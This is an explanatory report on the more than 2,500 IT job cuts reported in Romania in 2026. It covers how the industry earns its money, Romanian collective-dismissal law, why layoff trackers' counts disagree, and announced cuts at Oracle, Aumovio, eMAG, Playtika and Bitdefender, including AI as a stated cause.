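# Romania's IT job cuts in 2026 and the part AI played in them

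## Romania's IT industry and how it earns its money

Romania's information technology (IT) industry grew by selling skilled labour to foreign companies at prices well below Western European ones. Its engineers write, test and maintain software for banks, carmakers, retailers and technology groups. In October 2026 Romanian media reported that employers had cut more than 2,500 IT posts in the country that year, during a worldwide run of technology layoffs that many people blamed on artificial intelligence (AI) and cost reduction. The significance of that figure depends on how many people the industry employs, who pays them, and which job losses become public.

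### Three kinds of employer

An outsourcing firm sells its engineers' time, or finished projects, to clients, mostly abroad. Endava, which has its headquarters in London and offices in several Romanian cities, is a large example. Such a firm must pay its engineers every month, whether or not a client is paying for their work, so its managers closely watch utilisation and the bench. Utilisation is the share of available working time that the firm can bill to clients. The bench is the employees who draw a salary but have no client project. When a project ends, the people on it move to the bench and utilisation falls. The firm then has to find them new work, keep paying them without it, or let them go.

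A captive centre is a local office where a multinational employs its own staff to serve the parent company. At Microsoft's development centre in Bucharest, for example, engineers work on the group's products and the group pays their salaries. A captive centre has no outside clients, so its headcount depends on the parent's budget and can shrink even when the parent makes record profits.

A product company earns money from its own software, game or online shop. Bitdefender, a cybersecurity company from Bucharest, sells its antivirus programs to customers around the world. Its income depends on how many licences it sells, not how many hours its staff work, so no single customer's decision puts a whole team out of work.

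Many companies mix these businesses. The best evidence on the mix comes from a survey by ANIS, the employers' association of the software and services industry, which the consultancy behind Implement Consulting Group's *Stimulating the transition to a more innovative ICT industry in Romania* (2026) used in a study it wrote for the association. In 2023, 88% of medium and large companies made at least a quarter of their sales from outsourcing, and 39% made at least half. Among companies with fewer than ten employees the shares were 65% and 24%. (The study's prose gives lower figures for the "at least a quarter" group, but its chart shows that those cover only the band from 25% to 49%.)

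Turnover figures are consistent with this. Custom software, meaning programs written to a client's order, brought in €9.6 billion (54%) of IT companies' €17.7 billion turnover in 2024, according to Romania Insider's *ANIS cautiously optimistic for Romania's IT market after under-potential growth in 2024* (2025), though some of those clients are Romanian.

The relative importance of product companies is harder to establish. Implement Consulting Group estimates that "development companies", which keep their intellectual property, directly contributed 3.5% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2022, compared with 3.1% for outsourcing companies with a similar turnover. Yet ANIS itself, in Outsourcing Today's *Technology and innovation, under debate at ANIS International Summit 2026* (2026), said the industry earns its value mainly from services and less from its own products. A company that writes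 bespoke software could plausibly be counted as either development or outsourcing, so the near-even split probably overstates the contribution of product companies.

Guga and Spatari (2021) were more critical, arguing in *The Exception That Proves the Rule* that activities with low added value predominate in Romanian IT, as in other large sectors of the economy, and that cheap labour matters most to these activities. The employers have since moved closer to this view. Mihai Matei, vice-president of ANIS, said in June 2026 that the market had grown mainly through outsourcing and now had to shift towards innovation.

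### Four cities and many very small companies

The industry's main cities are Bucharest (the capital), Cluj-Napoca in the north-west, Timișoara in the west and Iași in the north-east, and all four have large technical universities. In a study for ABSL, the association of business service companies, Deloitte recommended Cluj-Napoca, Iași and Timișoara to investors, among other cities outside the capital, because they have large labour pools and produce many graduates. A cut of 200 jobs can be serious in Iași, though Bucharest's larger labour market might absorb it.

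ANIS's *Impactul industriei IT&C asupra economiei românești 2024* (2024) counted 45,467 companies in the industry in 2023. More than 96% of them had fewer than ten employees and an annual turnover of no more than €1 million. The layoffs reported in newspapers come from the few hundred largest companies.

### How many people, and how much of the economy

Published workforce figures mix two groups. The first is everyone employed by IT companies, including accountants and recruiters. The second is IT specialists, meaning people with technical jobs at any employer, such as a software company, a bank or a hospital.

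IT companies had 195,929 employees in 2024, according to an ANIS industry study summarised in Outsourcing Today's *IT&C becomes the leader in services exports*. That was slightly more than in 2023 but below the 2022 peak. Romania Insider described the three years as a plateau after the boom.

Romania had 222,000 ICT specialists across all sectors in 2024, according to Implement Consulting Group. The usual European definition is broad. Eurofound's *Share of ICT specialists in the total working population* (2026) includes managers of computer services, software developers and network specialists, as well as support technicians and people who install and repair telecoms equipment. Even so, ICT specialists made up only 2.7% of Romanian employment in 2025. The Cyprus Mail (2026), reporting data from the EU statistics office Eurostat, ranked Romania second from the bottom in the EU, above Greece.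 The EU average was 5.0%, according to Kralj (2026) in *Romania*, a country profile on an EU website about digital skills. Kralj also reports that Romania's share fell by 3.6% during 2025, which on rounded figures is a change from 2.8% to 2.7% of employment. This drop is too small to show that specialists were losing their jobs.

Romanian media most often quote a figure of 250,000 IT specialists, which neither source supports. Matei told a business event in Bucharest on 10 June 2026 that the country had "approximately 250,000 specialists" and that the industry contributed 8% of GDP, according to Income Magazine's *România are circa 250.000 de specialiști în IT*. He gave no definition, and his total is 28,000 above the figure for 2024, so it is best read as a generous round number. An earlier ANIS study, reported in Outsourcing Today's *The software industry contributes 13.6 billion Euro to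 the Romanian economy*, found just over 203,000 specialists in all companies. Only about 104,000 of them received the income tax exemption then open to people who created computer programs.

The 195,929 employees of IT companies are the better baseline for judging layoffs, because the press reports job cuts by company, not by occupation. The match is imperfect, since a car-parts maker may employ hundreds of programmers in an in-house centre that the statistics place under engineering or manufacturing.

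The industry's share of the economy varies even more with the definition:

- IT companies alone directly produced 5.01% of GDP in 2024, according to the ANIS study in Outsourcing Today.
- With telecommunications added, a grouping that Romanians call IT&C, the direct share was 6.67%. It had been 7.11% in 2022, and Seceleanu (2025), in *Direct Contribution of IT Industry To Romania GDP Formation Edges Up*, put the fall down to the communications side.
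- Implement Consulting Group arrives at about 8% for 2024, or €24 billion, using a wider definition of the industry than ANIS does. It also measures the share of total value added, which is smaller than GDP because it leaves out taxes on products.
- A figure of about 14%, which Agerpres' *Productivitatea muncii în sectorul IT&C, cu 16% peste media națională* (2026) carried in July 2026, adds the business that IT companies give their suppliers and the money that employees' households spend.

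ANIS has cited different figures at different times, and in February 2026 it told the state news agency Agerpres (2026) that the sector contributed "over 7%". None of the difference between 5% and 14% reflects growth. Guga and Spatari complained in 2021 that exaggerated figures were circulating about the sector's weight in GDP, exports and employment, and the spread suggests that their complaint was justified. The companies themselves produce the 5.01%, or the 6.67% if telecommunications is included.

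The industry's weight in foreign trade is less open to dispute. IT&C services made up 25.6% of Romania's services exports in 2024, and in the first seven months of 2025 the sector exported more than any other service industry, according to Outsourcing Today. The National Bank of Romania's *Raport anual 2025* puts the country's services surplus at €12.6 billion, or 3.3% of GDP, compared with a goods deficit of €32.5 billion. The services surplus grew by 7.3% in 2025, which the bank attributed to exports of transport services and of computer and information services. Foreign customers as a whole were therefore still buying more from Romania in the year before the cuts.

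### Why foreign companies came

Low labour costs were the main attraction. An hour of labour in the industry cost employers €24 in Romania in 2024, against an EU average of €46, according to Implement Consulting Group. Bulgaria (€22) and Hungary (€23) were slightly cheaper and Poland (€26) slightly more expensive, so Romania's cost advantage is much larger over Western Europe than over nearby countries.

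Romanians' command of English also helped. The country scored 593 on a widely used index of English proficiency, behind only Croatia among the countries in the region for which the study gives a score. Technical education helped less than the industry's publicity implies. Foreign companies found good engineers in Romania, but in 2023 the country produced 19 graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics per 1,000 inhabitants aged 20 to 29, fewer than the EU average of 22.

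The state used to exempt software employees from income tax, which raised their take-home pay at no cost to the employer. Companies could offer engineers competitive net salaries at lower gross pay, so the exemption worked in part as a subsidy for selling engineers' work abroad.

These advantages were already shrinking before 2026. Implement Consulting Group describes rising wages, a tighter supply of talent and clients who want more than programming capacity. It also lists AI as a threat, arguing that automation reduces the need for lower-cost labour. Turnover still grew by 13% in 2024, but Romania Insider put the real increase at only 7% to 8%.

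Under the same model, foreign clients and parent companies make many of the decisions about Romanian jobs. If a German insurer employs forty engineers in Cluj through an outsourcing firm and then postpones a new claims system, those engineers are left without a client project, however well they have worked and however healthy the Romanian economy is. In a captive centre, the parent company controls cuts more directly. It sets a target for the whole group, and local managers choose who will go to meet their share. Headquarters often supplies the stated reason for a cut as well, in wording meant for investors, which may reveal little about the Romanian office.

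### When a layoff leaves a public record

Romania's Labour Code treats layoffs as a collective dismissal when the number within 30 calendar days reaches a threshold, which depends on how many people the company employs. The count includes only dismissals for reasons unrelated to the individual employee, such as a lost contract or a reorganisation.

| Employees in the company | Dismissals within 30 days that make the layoff collective |
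|---|---|
| 21 to 99 | at least 10 |
| 100 to 299 | at least 10% of the staff |
| 300 or more | at least 30 |

An employer that plans to pass the threshold must first consult the trade union or the employees' representatives on ways to avoid the dismissals, reduce their number or soften their effects. It must give them written details of the reasons, the number and categories of people affected, the selection criteria and the compensation on offer. It must send a copy the same day to the territorial labour inspectorate and employment agency. The union or representatives have ten calendar days to make proposals, and the employer must answer within five.

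If the employer still wants to go ahead, it notifies both offices in writing, normally at least 30 calendar days before it issues the dismissal decisions. Each employee is then entitled to at least 20 working days' notice. The process usually takes about two months from the formal notification to the last day at work, so some jobs cut in an autumn announcement don't end until the following year.

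Smaller cuts don't trigger these requirements. A company with 2,000 employees can dismiss 29 of them in a month without collective consultation or a collective notice to either office. The rule doesn't apply to companies with 20 or fewer employees. More than 96% of the industry's companies have fewer than ten, though they account for a far smaller share of its jobs.

The other large gap is departures by mutual agreement, in which the employer offers money and the employee agrees to end the contract. The Labour Code counts other terminations initiated by the employer towards a collective dismissal only if there are at least five actual dismissals. If everyone accepts the offer, a company can cut a whole department without a collective dismissal, and the public may learn of it only when an employee talks to a journalist. Cuts to contractors are even harder to trace. Some Romanian engineers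 invoice their work through their own companies, and a firm that stops renewing their contracts has not legally dismissed anyone.

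## The press count of more than 2,500 jobs

The first article or report to give the figure of more than 2,500 IT jobs has not been traced, so it is unknown who counted them, which companies and months the count covers, and whether it measures cuts that employers had announced or jobs that had already ended. The figure matched the tone of Romanian press coverage. At the end of July, *Alertă în industria românească de IT* (Barză, 2026) had already described layoffs, frozen salaries and poor prospects for junior staff after two decades of steady hiring.

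The closest official check on the press count is the record of collective dismissals in all sectors kept by Romania's national employment agency, ANOFM. *Concedierile în România au crescut cu 26% în zece luni* (Dima, 2026) reports the agency's figures for January to August 2026, obtained by the news site Economedia. In that period, 208 employers announced plans to dismiss 22,146 people, and employers carried out 10,451 dismissals. *Peste 10.000 de români au fost concediați în 2026* (Hodea, 2026) also puts the number carried out at over 10,000.

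A loss of 2,500 IT jobs would equal about 11% of the dismissals announced in Romania, or 24% of those completed. It is unclear which share applies, because the press reports don't define whether they counted announced or completed cuts. Both percentages are also rough, since the press count may cover different months from the dismissal figures and may include departures outside the collective dismissal procedure.

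The agency's figures for Bucharest weakly suggest that the press count covers announced job cuts, or includes departures by mutual agreement, rather than only completed dismissals. Employers in the capital completed 3,583 collective dismissals by the end of August. Dima lists 1,265 of them in gambling, 584 in secretarial services and 416 in the repair and installation of machinery, which leaves 1,318 for all other activities, including IT. Even if all 1,318 were in IT, a total of 2,500 completed IT dismissals by August would have required nearly 1,200 in other cities, unless some IT employers were registered under one of the listed activities.

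### How a layoff tracker works

Most published totals of technology job cuts come from layoff trackers, which are websites or reports that add up cuts from press coverage, company statements and official notices. Their compilers assign each cut a number, date, place and industry. For example, the currency company RationalFX combines the notices that US employers must file before large layoffs with reports from the news site TechCrunch and entries from two other trackers, TrueUp and Layoffs.fyi, according to ITEdgeNews' *Amazon accounts for over half of 2026's global tech layoffs* (2026).

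The number is often the least reliable part of a press count. The business news outlet NDTV Profit counted more than 5,000 technology jobs affected in October 2026. EconoTimes' *October Tech Layoff Plans and Cuts Top 5,000, NDTV Profit Tally Says* (2026) shows that the evidence that month was uneven. Netflix's chief executives told employees they planned to cut about 6% of the workforce, or roughly 1,000 jobs. eBay announced a cut of about 9% without a headcount, and the news agency Reuters estimated it at 1,100 jobs. Amazon confirmed cuts in two divisions but gave no totals. Reuters, citing unnamed people, reported fewer than 1,000 in one division and no more than 250 in the other. Entering 1,250 for Amazon would therefore treat the sum of two upper limits as a count.

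Oracle's June layoff in Romania poses the same problem on a smaller scale. The Next Web's *Oracle cuts about 500 jobs in Romania as AI restructuring rolls on* (2026) notes that the company had not commented publicly on the exact number. Eurofound's database of large restructurings lists up to 526 planned job losses. The research firm TradingPlatforms put the number at roughly 600, according to Compare the Cloud's *Tech Sector Hits 154,000 Layoffs in H1 2026* (2026). Using the highest figure instead of the lowest would change a Romanian total of 2,500 by 4%.

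### Where the counts go wrong

Employers can announce far more dismissals than they complete. In the Romanian employment agency's data for the first eight months of 2026, completed collective dismissals came to 47% of announced ones. Part of the gap is delay, since the legal procedure takes about two months. But employers were also completing dismissals they had announced late in 2025, which should offset much of that delay. The ratio was almost the same a year earlier, when employers announced 17,201 dismissals and completed 8,251. Many announced dismissals probably never happen, or the employees leave by mutual agreement instead. When employees leave by agreement, the job still disappears, so a count of announcements would overstate dismissals by more than it overstates lost jobs.

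Multinationals cause a different problem because many announce one number for the whole group, and trackers tend to assign it to the company's home city or country. Newswav's *Global tech layoffs top 30,000 in early 2026* (2026) ranked Seattle as the worst-affected city, with 16,590 workers laid off. Amazon, which is based there, had just announced 16,000 cuts across the company, so the Seattle figure evidently includes nearly all of them.

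TradingPlatforms also appears to assign layoffs to the country where a company has its headquarters. In August it attributed 660 enterprise software layoffs at two companies to Israel, according to IANS's *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (2026). One of the companies was presumably Monday.com, an Israeli company that cut roughly 620 jobs across its global workforce. Under this method, an engineer Amazon dismissed in Iași would count toward the totals for Seattle and the United States. Anyone compiling a Romanian count has to find the local share separately, from employees, local managers or official notices. If none of these sources provides a number, the compiler must guess or leave the cut out.

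Press counts can easily miss smaller employers. Eurofound's database covers only large-scale cuts reported in the main national media and on company websites. A software firm in Cluj that lays off eight people will not appear in it, and most Romanian IT companies are smaller than such a firm. Coverage also varies by country. Newswav found no confirmed cuts in China in early 2026 but warned that reporting from there was limited, so layoffs may have gone unreported.

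The way a compiler classifies jobs can raise or lower the total. The Romanian online shop eMAG announced a cut of about 300 jobs, which Eurofound filed under retail. A count limited to computer programming companies would miss them, but counting all 300 as IT jobs would probably be too many, because the cuts fell mainly on the company's offline business, where it was closing several showrooms, and on staff who process content. Worldwide trackers have the same ambiguity. Gonzales (2026) notes in *Tech Layoffs 2026* that TrueUp's total covers people at technology companies, whether or not their jobs are technical.

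The eMAG entry also gives an announcement date, 20 May 2026, that is later than the expected end of the cuts, 30 April 2026. Its description places the reduction in early 2026, so the May date may be when somebody reported or recorded it. Anyone who used that date to sort cuts by month would put these 300 jobs in the wrong part of the year.

### One cut, two possible years

The choice of date matters most when a restructuring runs across the end of a year. Aumovio, a car-technology supplier formerly part of Continental, announced in December 2025 that it would cut between 641 and 1,000 jobs in Romania by the end of 2026. All of these cuts would count toward 2025 if dated by announcement, but most or all would count toward 2026 if dated by when they took effect.

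If the Romanian total is exactly 2,500 and includes Aumovio, counting the company's cuts in 2025 instead would reduce the 2026 total to between 1,500 and 1,859. If the total is 2,500 without Aumovio, counting its cuts in 2026 would raise it to between 3,141 and 3,500. The year assigned to one company's cuts therefore changes the total by between a quarter and two fifths. There is also a case for excluding Aumovio altogether, since it makes car parts, although it employs many software engineers.

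The same choice arises at the end of 2026. eBay and the software company HubSpot announced their cuts in October but expected to complete most of them in the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes. Counting jobs when the cuts take effect, rather than when they are announced, would move most of these from 2026 to 2027.

The Romanian figure, published in October, was also soon out of date. On 13 November, Negrea (2026) reported in *O mare companie de IT din România concediază sute de angajați* that about 300 employees of the outsourcing firm Endava would leave in the following weeks. Adding those departures would raise a total of 2,500 by 12%, to 2,800.

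### Why the worldwide totals disagree

The worldwide figure of about 196,000 comes from TrueUp. Gonzales gives TrueUp's total as 196,349 people on 23 October 2026 and cautions that it includes announced reductions. A week later, Qué!'s *Los despidos tecnológicos de 2026 rozan los 197.000* (2026) reported slightly more than 197,000. Other trackers arrive at very different totals, so the closeness of these two figures makes the count look more precise than it is.

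The disagreement is clearest for 2025, a complete year. TrueUp counted 245,953 job cuts, according to IBTimes UK's *Tech Layoffs Surge to 59,000 in 2026* (2026). RationalFX counted almost 245,000, according to Brandsit's *Where have IT jobs gone?*. Layoffs.fyi counted about half as many, 122,549 at 257 companies, according to NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs*.

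The near match between two of the three trackers, RationalFX and TrueUp, is weak support for the higher figure because RationalFX uses TrueUp's entries, at least in its 2026 counts. Pooling trackers can also inflate the total, since a careless compiler will count a cut twice if two trackers record it under different dates or names.

Differences in coverage probably explain much of the gap between TrueUp and Layoffs.fyi. By late March 2026, TrueUp had already recorded 171 layoffs, averaging about 346 jobs each. Layoffs.fyi's total for all of 2025 came from 257 companies, with an average of about 477 jobs each. The comparison is imperfect because one company can have several layoffs in a year, but it suggests that TrueUp includes many more cuts, and smaller ones. This could be because TrueUp defines technology companies more broadly or is more willing to accept unconfirmed reports.

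The totals for 2026 cover different periods and areas as well:

| Tracker | Coverage in 2026 | Jobs cut | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueUp | Worldwide, to late March | 59,121 | IBTimes UK |
| TradingPlatforms | Worldwide, first half of the year | 154,000 | Compare the Cloud |
| TradingPlatforms | Worldwide, to early August | 163,427 | IANS |
| Crunchbase | United States only, January to August | at least 94,046 | EconoTimes |
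| TrueUp | Worldwide, to 23 October | 196,349 | Gonzales |

In September, the Russian technology news site CNews published a much lower estimate in *ИТ-компании избавляются от сотрудников* (2026), forecasting almost 130,000 dismissals for the whole year. TrueUp's count passed that level well before the end of October. CNews also expected the 2026 total to exceed the previous year's. Its forecast is higher than Layoffs.fyi's count for 2025 but far below TrueUp's, so it probably rests on Layoffs.fyi or a similarly narrow count.

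Joining figures from different trackers can create a false trend. Capital's *Valul de concedieri din tehnologie continuă în 2026* (2026) gave Romanian readers a worldwide total of more than 160,000 at mid-year, and by October the figure in circulation was about 196,000. Read as one series, these totals imply that layoffs slowed sharply in the second half of the year. Similarly, if TrueUp's October total is placed after TradingPlatforms' August total, the average falls from about 740 cuts a day to about 430. Differences in coverage alone could produce that drop.

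Even a single tracker's figures can be inconsistent. TradingPlatforms attributed 25,754 cuts to Oracle in its half-year count but 25,254 in August. A running total should not fall, so either TradingPlatforms revised its data or one figure contains a typo.

TrueUp's own series gives a cleaner comparison over time. In March its average was 704 cuts a day, and IBTimes UK reported that the year's total could reach 265,000. Newswav projected 273,305 from an even earlier count. Amazon's 16,000 cuts in January had inflated both projections. By 23 October TrueUp's average had fallen to about 663 a day, or roughly 242,000 over a full year, slightly fewer than in 2025. Crunchbase, by contrast, found 16.8% more cuts in the United States in January to August than in the same months of 2025. The trackers therefore show different trends as well as different totals. TrueUp's data, the source of the 196,000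 figure, suggests a second year of high layoffs, with little sign of a new surge.

Romania's 2,500 job cuts would be about 1.3% of TrueUp's October total, or 1.9% of the annual total that CNews forecast. Neither percentage is a true national share, because Oracle's worldwide number already includes its Romanian layoffs, and a worldwide tracker may leave out a car supplier such as Aumovio that a Romanian journalist would include.

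## Cuts announced by multinationals and product companies

Company announcements are the most detailed public evidence on which employers cut jobs in Romania. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, has run a database of large restructurings since 2002. Each entry gives the planned number of job losses, the dates and an industry code, and usually the reasons and severance terms. The entries rely largely on press reports and can repeat their errors. Some give a range that starts at zero, such as "0 to 526", so the higher number is best read as a maximum.

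The table lists seven cases from late 2025 and 2026. Each share is the planned job losses as a proportion of the company's staff in Romania, except that Bitdefender's is based on its entire workforce and Bosch's on staff at its Timișoara centre.

| Employer | Announced | Planned losses in Romania | Share of staff | Industry in the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, first round | 6 November 2025 | up to 404 | 9% | Computer programming |
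| Bitdefender | 14 November 2025 | 125 | 8% | Computer consultancy |
| Aumovio | 3 December 2025 | 641 to 1,000 | uncertain | Computer programming |
| Bosch Global Business Services | 10 December 2025 | 510 by 2030 | 28% | Car parts |
| Playtika | 14 January 2026 | not published | unknown | Computer programming |
| eMAG | early 2026 | about 300 | 3% | Retail |
| Oracle, second round | 25 June 2026 | up to 526 | 12% to 13% | Computer programming |

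Only three of these announcements date from 2026, and only two of those have a figure for Romania. The two figures total 826 jobs. Adding Aumovio's maximum would still leave the total several hundred short of the press count of 2,500, so the rest must come from Playtika, employers outside the table, or cuts that belong partly to 2025.

### Oracle's two rounds

Oracle, an American company that sells databases, business software and cloud services, is one of the largest IT employers in Romania. Its first round of cuts there was part of a worldwide programme. Eurofound's *Oracle, Internal restructuring in World* (2025) dates the programme to 5 September 2025 and reports more than 3,000 job cuts, 404 of them in Romania. Oracle's worldwide headcount fell by much more than that in the year to May 2026, from 162,000 to about 141,000, according to The Next Web, though that drop also includes later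 rounds and ordinary departures.

Oracle's Romanian cuts have three different dates in the same database. Eurofound's *Oracle, Internal restructuring in Romania* (2025) gives 6 November as the announcement date, with departures due by the end of the year, while the factsheet on the second round puts the announcement in December. The September date probably refers to the global programme, the November date to the Romanian announcement and the December date to the departures.

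Oracle employed more than 4,400 people across three companies in Romania at the time. Worldwide, the programme covered its cloud infrastructure and health divisions, among others, and affected software developers, technical support staff and consultants. There is no published breakdown by division for Romania. Oracle said it was moving resources towards cloud services, infrastructure and AI.

It offered three months' wages to employees with up to three years' service, rising to twelve months' wages for those with at least eleven and a half years. It also gave two months' notice, about twice the legal minimum.

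The second round began on the morning of 25 June 2026. Eurofound's *Oracle, Internal restructuring in Romania* (2026) reports roughly 526 dismissals across Oracle's three main Romanian companies and a fourth, Oracle Sovereign Cloud Tech Romania. StartupCafe's *Oracle face concedieri în România* (2026) gives the same number and credits it to the business site Profit.ro, which cited a document setting out the terms, so both figures may come from a single report.

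Oracle did not confirm the number of job cuts. It also issued no detailed statement on the round, according to *Oracle job cuts hit Romania again as AI restructuring widens* in HRD, a trade publication for personnel managers. Hostiuc reported that morning, in *Oracle Romania Set to Lay Off another 500 Employees*, that 500 people would lose their jobs immediately. In practice, they stopped working but stayed on the payroll. The document cited by Profit.ro gave them two months of garden leave, meaning notice on full pay with no work to do, followed by severance of three to twelve monthly salaries depending on length of service. Most of these jobs would have ended between late August and 30 September, the end date in the database.

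Employees gave The Times of India a different account of the severance, according to People Matters, another personnel publication. They said Oracle offered one month's salary for every completed year of service, plus about three more months. Under that formula, an employee would get twelve months' salary after nine years and, unless Oracle applied a cap, eighteen after fifteen. In the first round, severance reached its maximum only after eleven and a half years. Either Oracle improved the terms for mid-career employees or the employees simplified them. Oracle has not publicly confirmed the package.

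Several employees also told reporters that their notices referred to "proposed" layoffs, which left them unsure whether the decision was final. The word may reflect the consultation that Romanian law requires before a collective dismissal. The notices reportedly went out in phases, so employees who had not received one could not tell whether their jobs were safe. Some who had received one could still use their company accounts.

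StartupCafe lists the average number of employees in 2025 as 1,902 at Oracle Romania, 1,749 at Oracle Global Services Romania and 637 at Oracle Sovereign Cloud Romania, a total of 4,288. The Next Web presents this total as the headcount at the end of the year, but it is probably an average that includes many months before the first cuts. If so, Oracle had nearer 4,000 employees in Romania by June, and the second round removed up to 13% of them. Together the two rounds came to as many as 930 jobs, about a fifth of the people Oracle employed in Romania in the autumn of 2025.

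Oracle does not seem to have singled Romania out. The first round equalled about 9% of its Romanian staff, in a financial year when the group's headcount fell by 13%. The June round came just after that year ended. A former employee told the newspaper Ziarul Financiar that it was part of the same restructuring and that the list of names had been ready since the spring.

The Romanian companies' accounts do little to explain the decision. Their combined revenue rose by 7.5% in 2025, to about 1.79 billion lei (€355 million), but they went from a small profit to a loss of 34.8 million lei. A captive centre often earns most of its revenue from its parent company, so higher revenue does not necessarily mean that customer demand grew. Severance pay for the first round of cuts may account for some of the loss.

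Oracle's stated reason for the cuts changed between rounds. In June 2026 it attributed them to an internal review of team structures to remove overlapping roles, and Eurofound's summary does not mention AI. Yet Oracle said in its annual report that adopting AI had already led to workforce reductions and might lead to more. StartupCafe attributes the layoffs that Oracle announced worldwide in April to the financial pressure of its huge investments in AI infrastructure. Any of these reasons could explain the job losses in Romania, and Oracle has not said publicly which one applied to which team.

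Oracle carried out another round of layoffs in September. A day later, its new finance chief told employees that the company did not want to "do more with fewer people" (Popa, 2026, *Directorul financiar al Oracle spune că firma nu vrea să facă*). It is unclear how many of the jobs cut, if any, were in Romania.

### The union's complaint against Oracle

Oracle's Romanian employees had a union before the first round of job cuts. Since July 2025, the union had been asking Oracle Global Services Romania to negotiate a collective agreement, which sets pay and conditions for the whole workforce and can fix severance in advance. On 6 July 2026, the National Trade Union Bloc (BNS), the confederation that includes the union's federation, accused the company of evading those talks.

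*IT giant accused by BNS of firing union leaders* (Dumitru, 2026) reports the confederation's claims about Oracle. BNS says the union side sent six formal notices in nearly a year, but Oracle did not call a meeting, propose a date or supply the information needed for bargaining. It also accuses the company of dismissing the union's leaders shortly after employees founded the union. BNS says Oracle workers in Spain, France, Italy, Germany, Austria, the Netherlands and Belgium already have collective agreements.

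Oracle's position is known mainly from the account of its opponent, BNS. BNS describes one substantive reply, from May 2026, in which Oracle wrote that its position "does not constitute a refusal". Oracle got the union's name wrong in the letter, and BNS says no steps towards negotiation followed.

The legal question is whether Oracle met its duties under Law 367/2022 on social dialogue. According to Capital's *Oracle este acuzată că blochează dialogul social*, the law obliges employers to start collective bargaining and to inform and consult employees' representatives. BNS first complained to the labour inspectorate in Bucharest, then to the national inspectorate when the legal deadline passed without an answer. It also raised the case with Roxana Mînzatu, the European commissioner for social rights and jobs. The notices and complaints should be easy to verify, but the accusation about the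 union's leaders is harder to judge without Oracle's reasons for dismissing them.

In its complaint, BNS says that in the autumn of 2025 Oracle asked people to sign individual agreements, with terms conditional on signing, instead of negotiating a common framework. If many of the 404 left this way, their departures may be missing from the official count of completed dismissals, even though the press and BNS describe the round as a collective layoff. The practice also made it harder for employees to respond together, because each person had to weigh a good offer against the risk of refusing it alone.

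### Aumovio and software for cars

Aumovio, the car-technology supplier, separated from the German group Continental in 2025 and listed on the stock exchange that September. Eurofound's *Aumovio, Internal restructuring in Romania* (2025) lists planned cuts of at least 288 jobs in Iași, 236 in Timișoara and 117 in Sibiu. These add up to 641, the lower end of the range. The factsheet does not break down the upper end, 1,000, by city.

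Aumovio's cuts affect every part of its Romanian business, including the divisions for driver displays and controls, braking and safety, vehicle networks and automated driving. The company described them as part of a worldwide plan to optimise operations and change its strategic direction. It did not mention AI in that description, which is general enough to cover almost any cause.

Aumovio pays less severance than Oracle, whose staff had no collective agreement but received about twice as much at the top of the scale. Aumovio's agreement gives one to six monthly wages, depending on length of service, plus one or two more for people over 50 or 55 and for vulnerable employees. Workers therefore knew the terms before the layoff, and the company could not unilaterally offer less.

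The share of Aumovio's staff affected is uncertain because the available headcount looks too low. Eurofound gives a workforce of 1,803 at the end of 2024, before Aumovio was a separate company. On that figure, the cuts would remove between 36% and 55% of the staff, which seems too many for a plan to optimise a continuing business. The figure probably covers only one of the legal entities that Aumovio took over from Continental.

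Whether these are IT jobs also depends on the definition. An engineer who programs a car's brake controls does the same kind of work as a programmer at a software firm, and could often move between the two. Other people at the same site may design circuits or test hardware. Eurofound files Aumovio's December cuts under computer programming, so a count of IT cuts based on its codes would include all 641 to 1,000 jobs, even those of hardware testers. In June it had filed up to 870 cuts at Continental Romania, including some in the same three cities, under the manufacture of rubber products, because Continental also makes tyres. The count would therefore miss any software engineers who lost their jobs there.

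Aumovio's programmers belong in a count of Romania's technical jobs, but they should be left out of a comparison with the 195,929 employees of IT companies unless official statistics class Aumovio as an IT company.

### Product companies: eMAG, Playtika and Bitdefender

eMAG is a product company in the sense that it earns its money from its own online shop, but it is a retailer first. Eurofound's *eMAG, Internal restructuring in Romania* (2026) puts the cut at about 3% of the workforce, which implies a staff of around 10,000. The company blamed a fall in consumer spending. It also said that it did not expect further restructuring in 2026. There is no published information on severance.

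At the same time, eMAG planned to invest 1.2 billion lei during the year in logistics and technology, including 200 million lei for AI. AI did not necessarily replace all 300 people. The showroom closures can be explained without it, because a retailer that sells less can save money by closing shops. AI is a more plausible cause of the cuts among content-processing staff, some of whom probably prepared text and images for product pages, a task that language models do well. The number of people in each group is not public.

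Eurofound's *Playtika, Internal restructuring in World* (2026) records that Playtika, an Israeli maker of mobile games, planned to cut 500 to 520 of its roughly 3,500 jobs worldwide, or around 15%, during the first quarter of 2026. Teams in Romania were among those affected, but the number of Romanian jobs is missing. Estimating it from the worldwide percentage would be unreliable because Playtika does not spread its cuts evenly. At least 80 of the 160 jobs it cut in 2025 were in Poland.

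Playtika gave more specific reasons than most companies, saying it wanted to concentrate on fewer games, remove layers of management and rely more on AI and automation. If it stopped investing in a game made partly in Romania, the artists, testers and marketing staff on that game could lose their jobs along with the programmers. Some of these IT company employees would not be IT specialists.

The cuts also reached Bitdefender, a large cybersecurity software company with Romanian roots, which announced 125 dismissals from a workforce of 1,650 in November 2025. The division that sells to businesses was most affected. According to Eurofound's *Bitdefender, Internal restructuring in Romania* (2025), the company promised severance, help finding new work and access to internal vacancies, but the factsheet gives no amounts. Bitdefender described the decision as modernisation in line with changes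 in the cybersecurity market and denied that it was a short-term cost-cutting measure. That denial is difficult to test from outside, since a company can save money and reorganise at the same time. The dismissals were due by the end of 2025, so they should not count towards the 2026 cuts.

### The notices in Iași in 2025

Large cuts in Romanian technology centres began before 2026. By 24 July 2025, eight IT companies in Iași had notified the local labour inspectorate that they intended to dismiss nearly 1,500 people, most of them in software, according to *Eight IT companies in Iasi have announced collective redundancies* (Eftene, 2025), a digest of reports by the news sites Presshub, Gândul and Ziare.com. The planned dismissals in this one city, notified in less than seven months, equalled about 60% of the later press count for the whole country in 2026.

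These were notices of planned dismissals, but some coverage treated them as completed. Gândul's headline referred to 1,500 officially notified dismissals, while Ziare.com's said that companies had already dismissed 1,500 employees. Many announced dismissals never happen, so the final number in Iași may have been well below 1,500.

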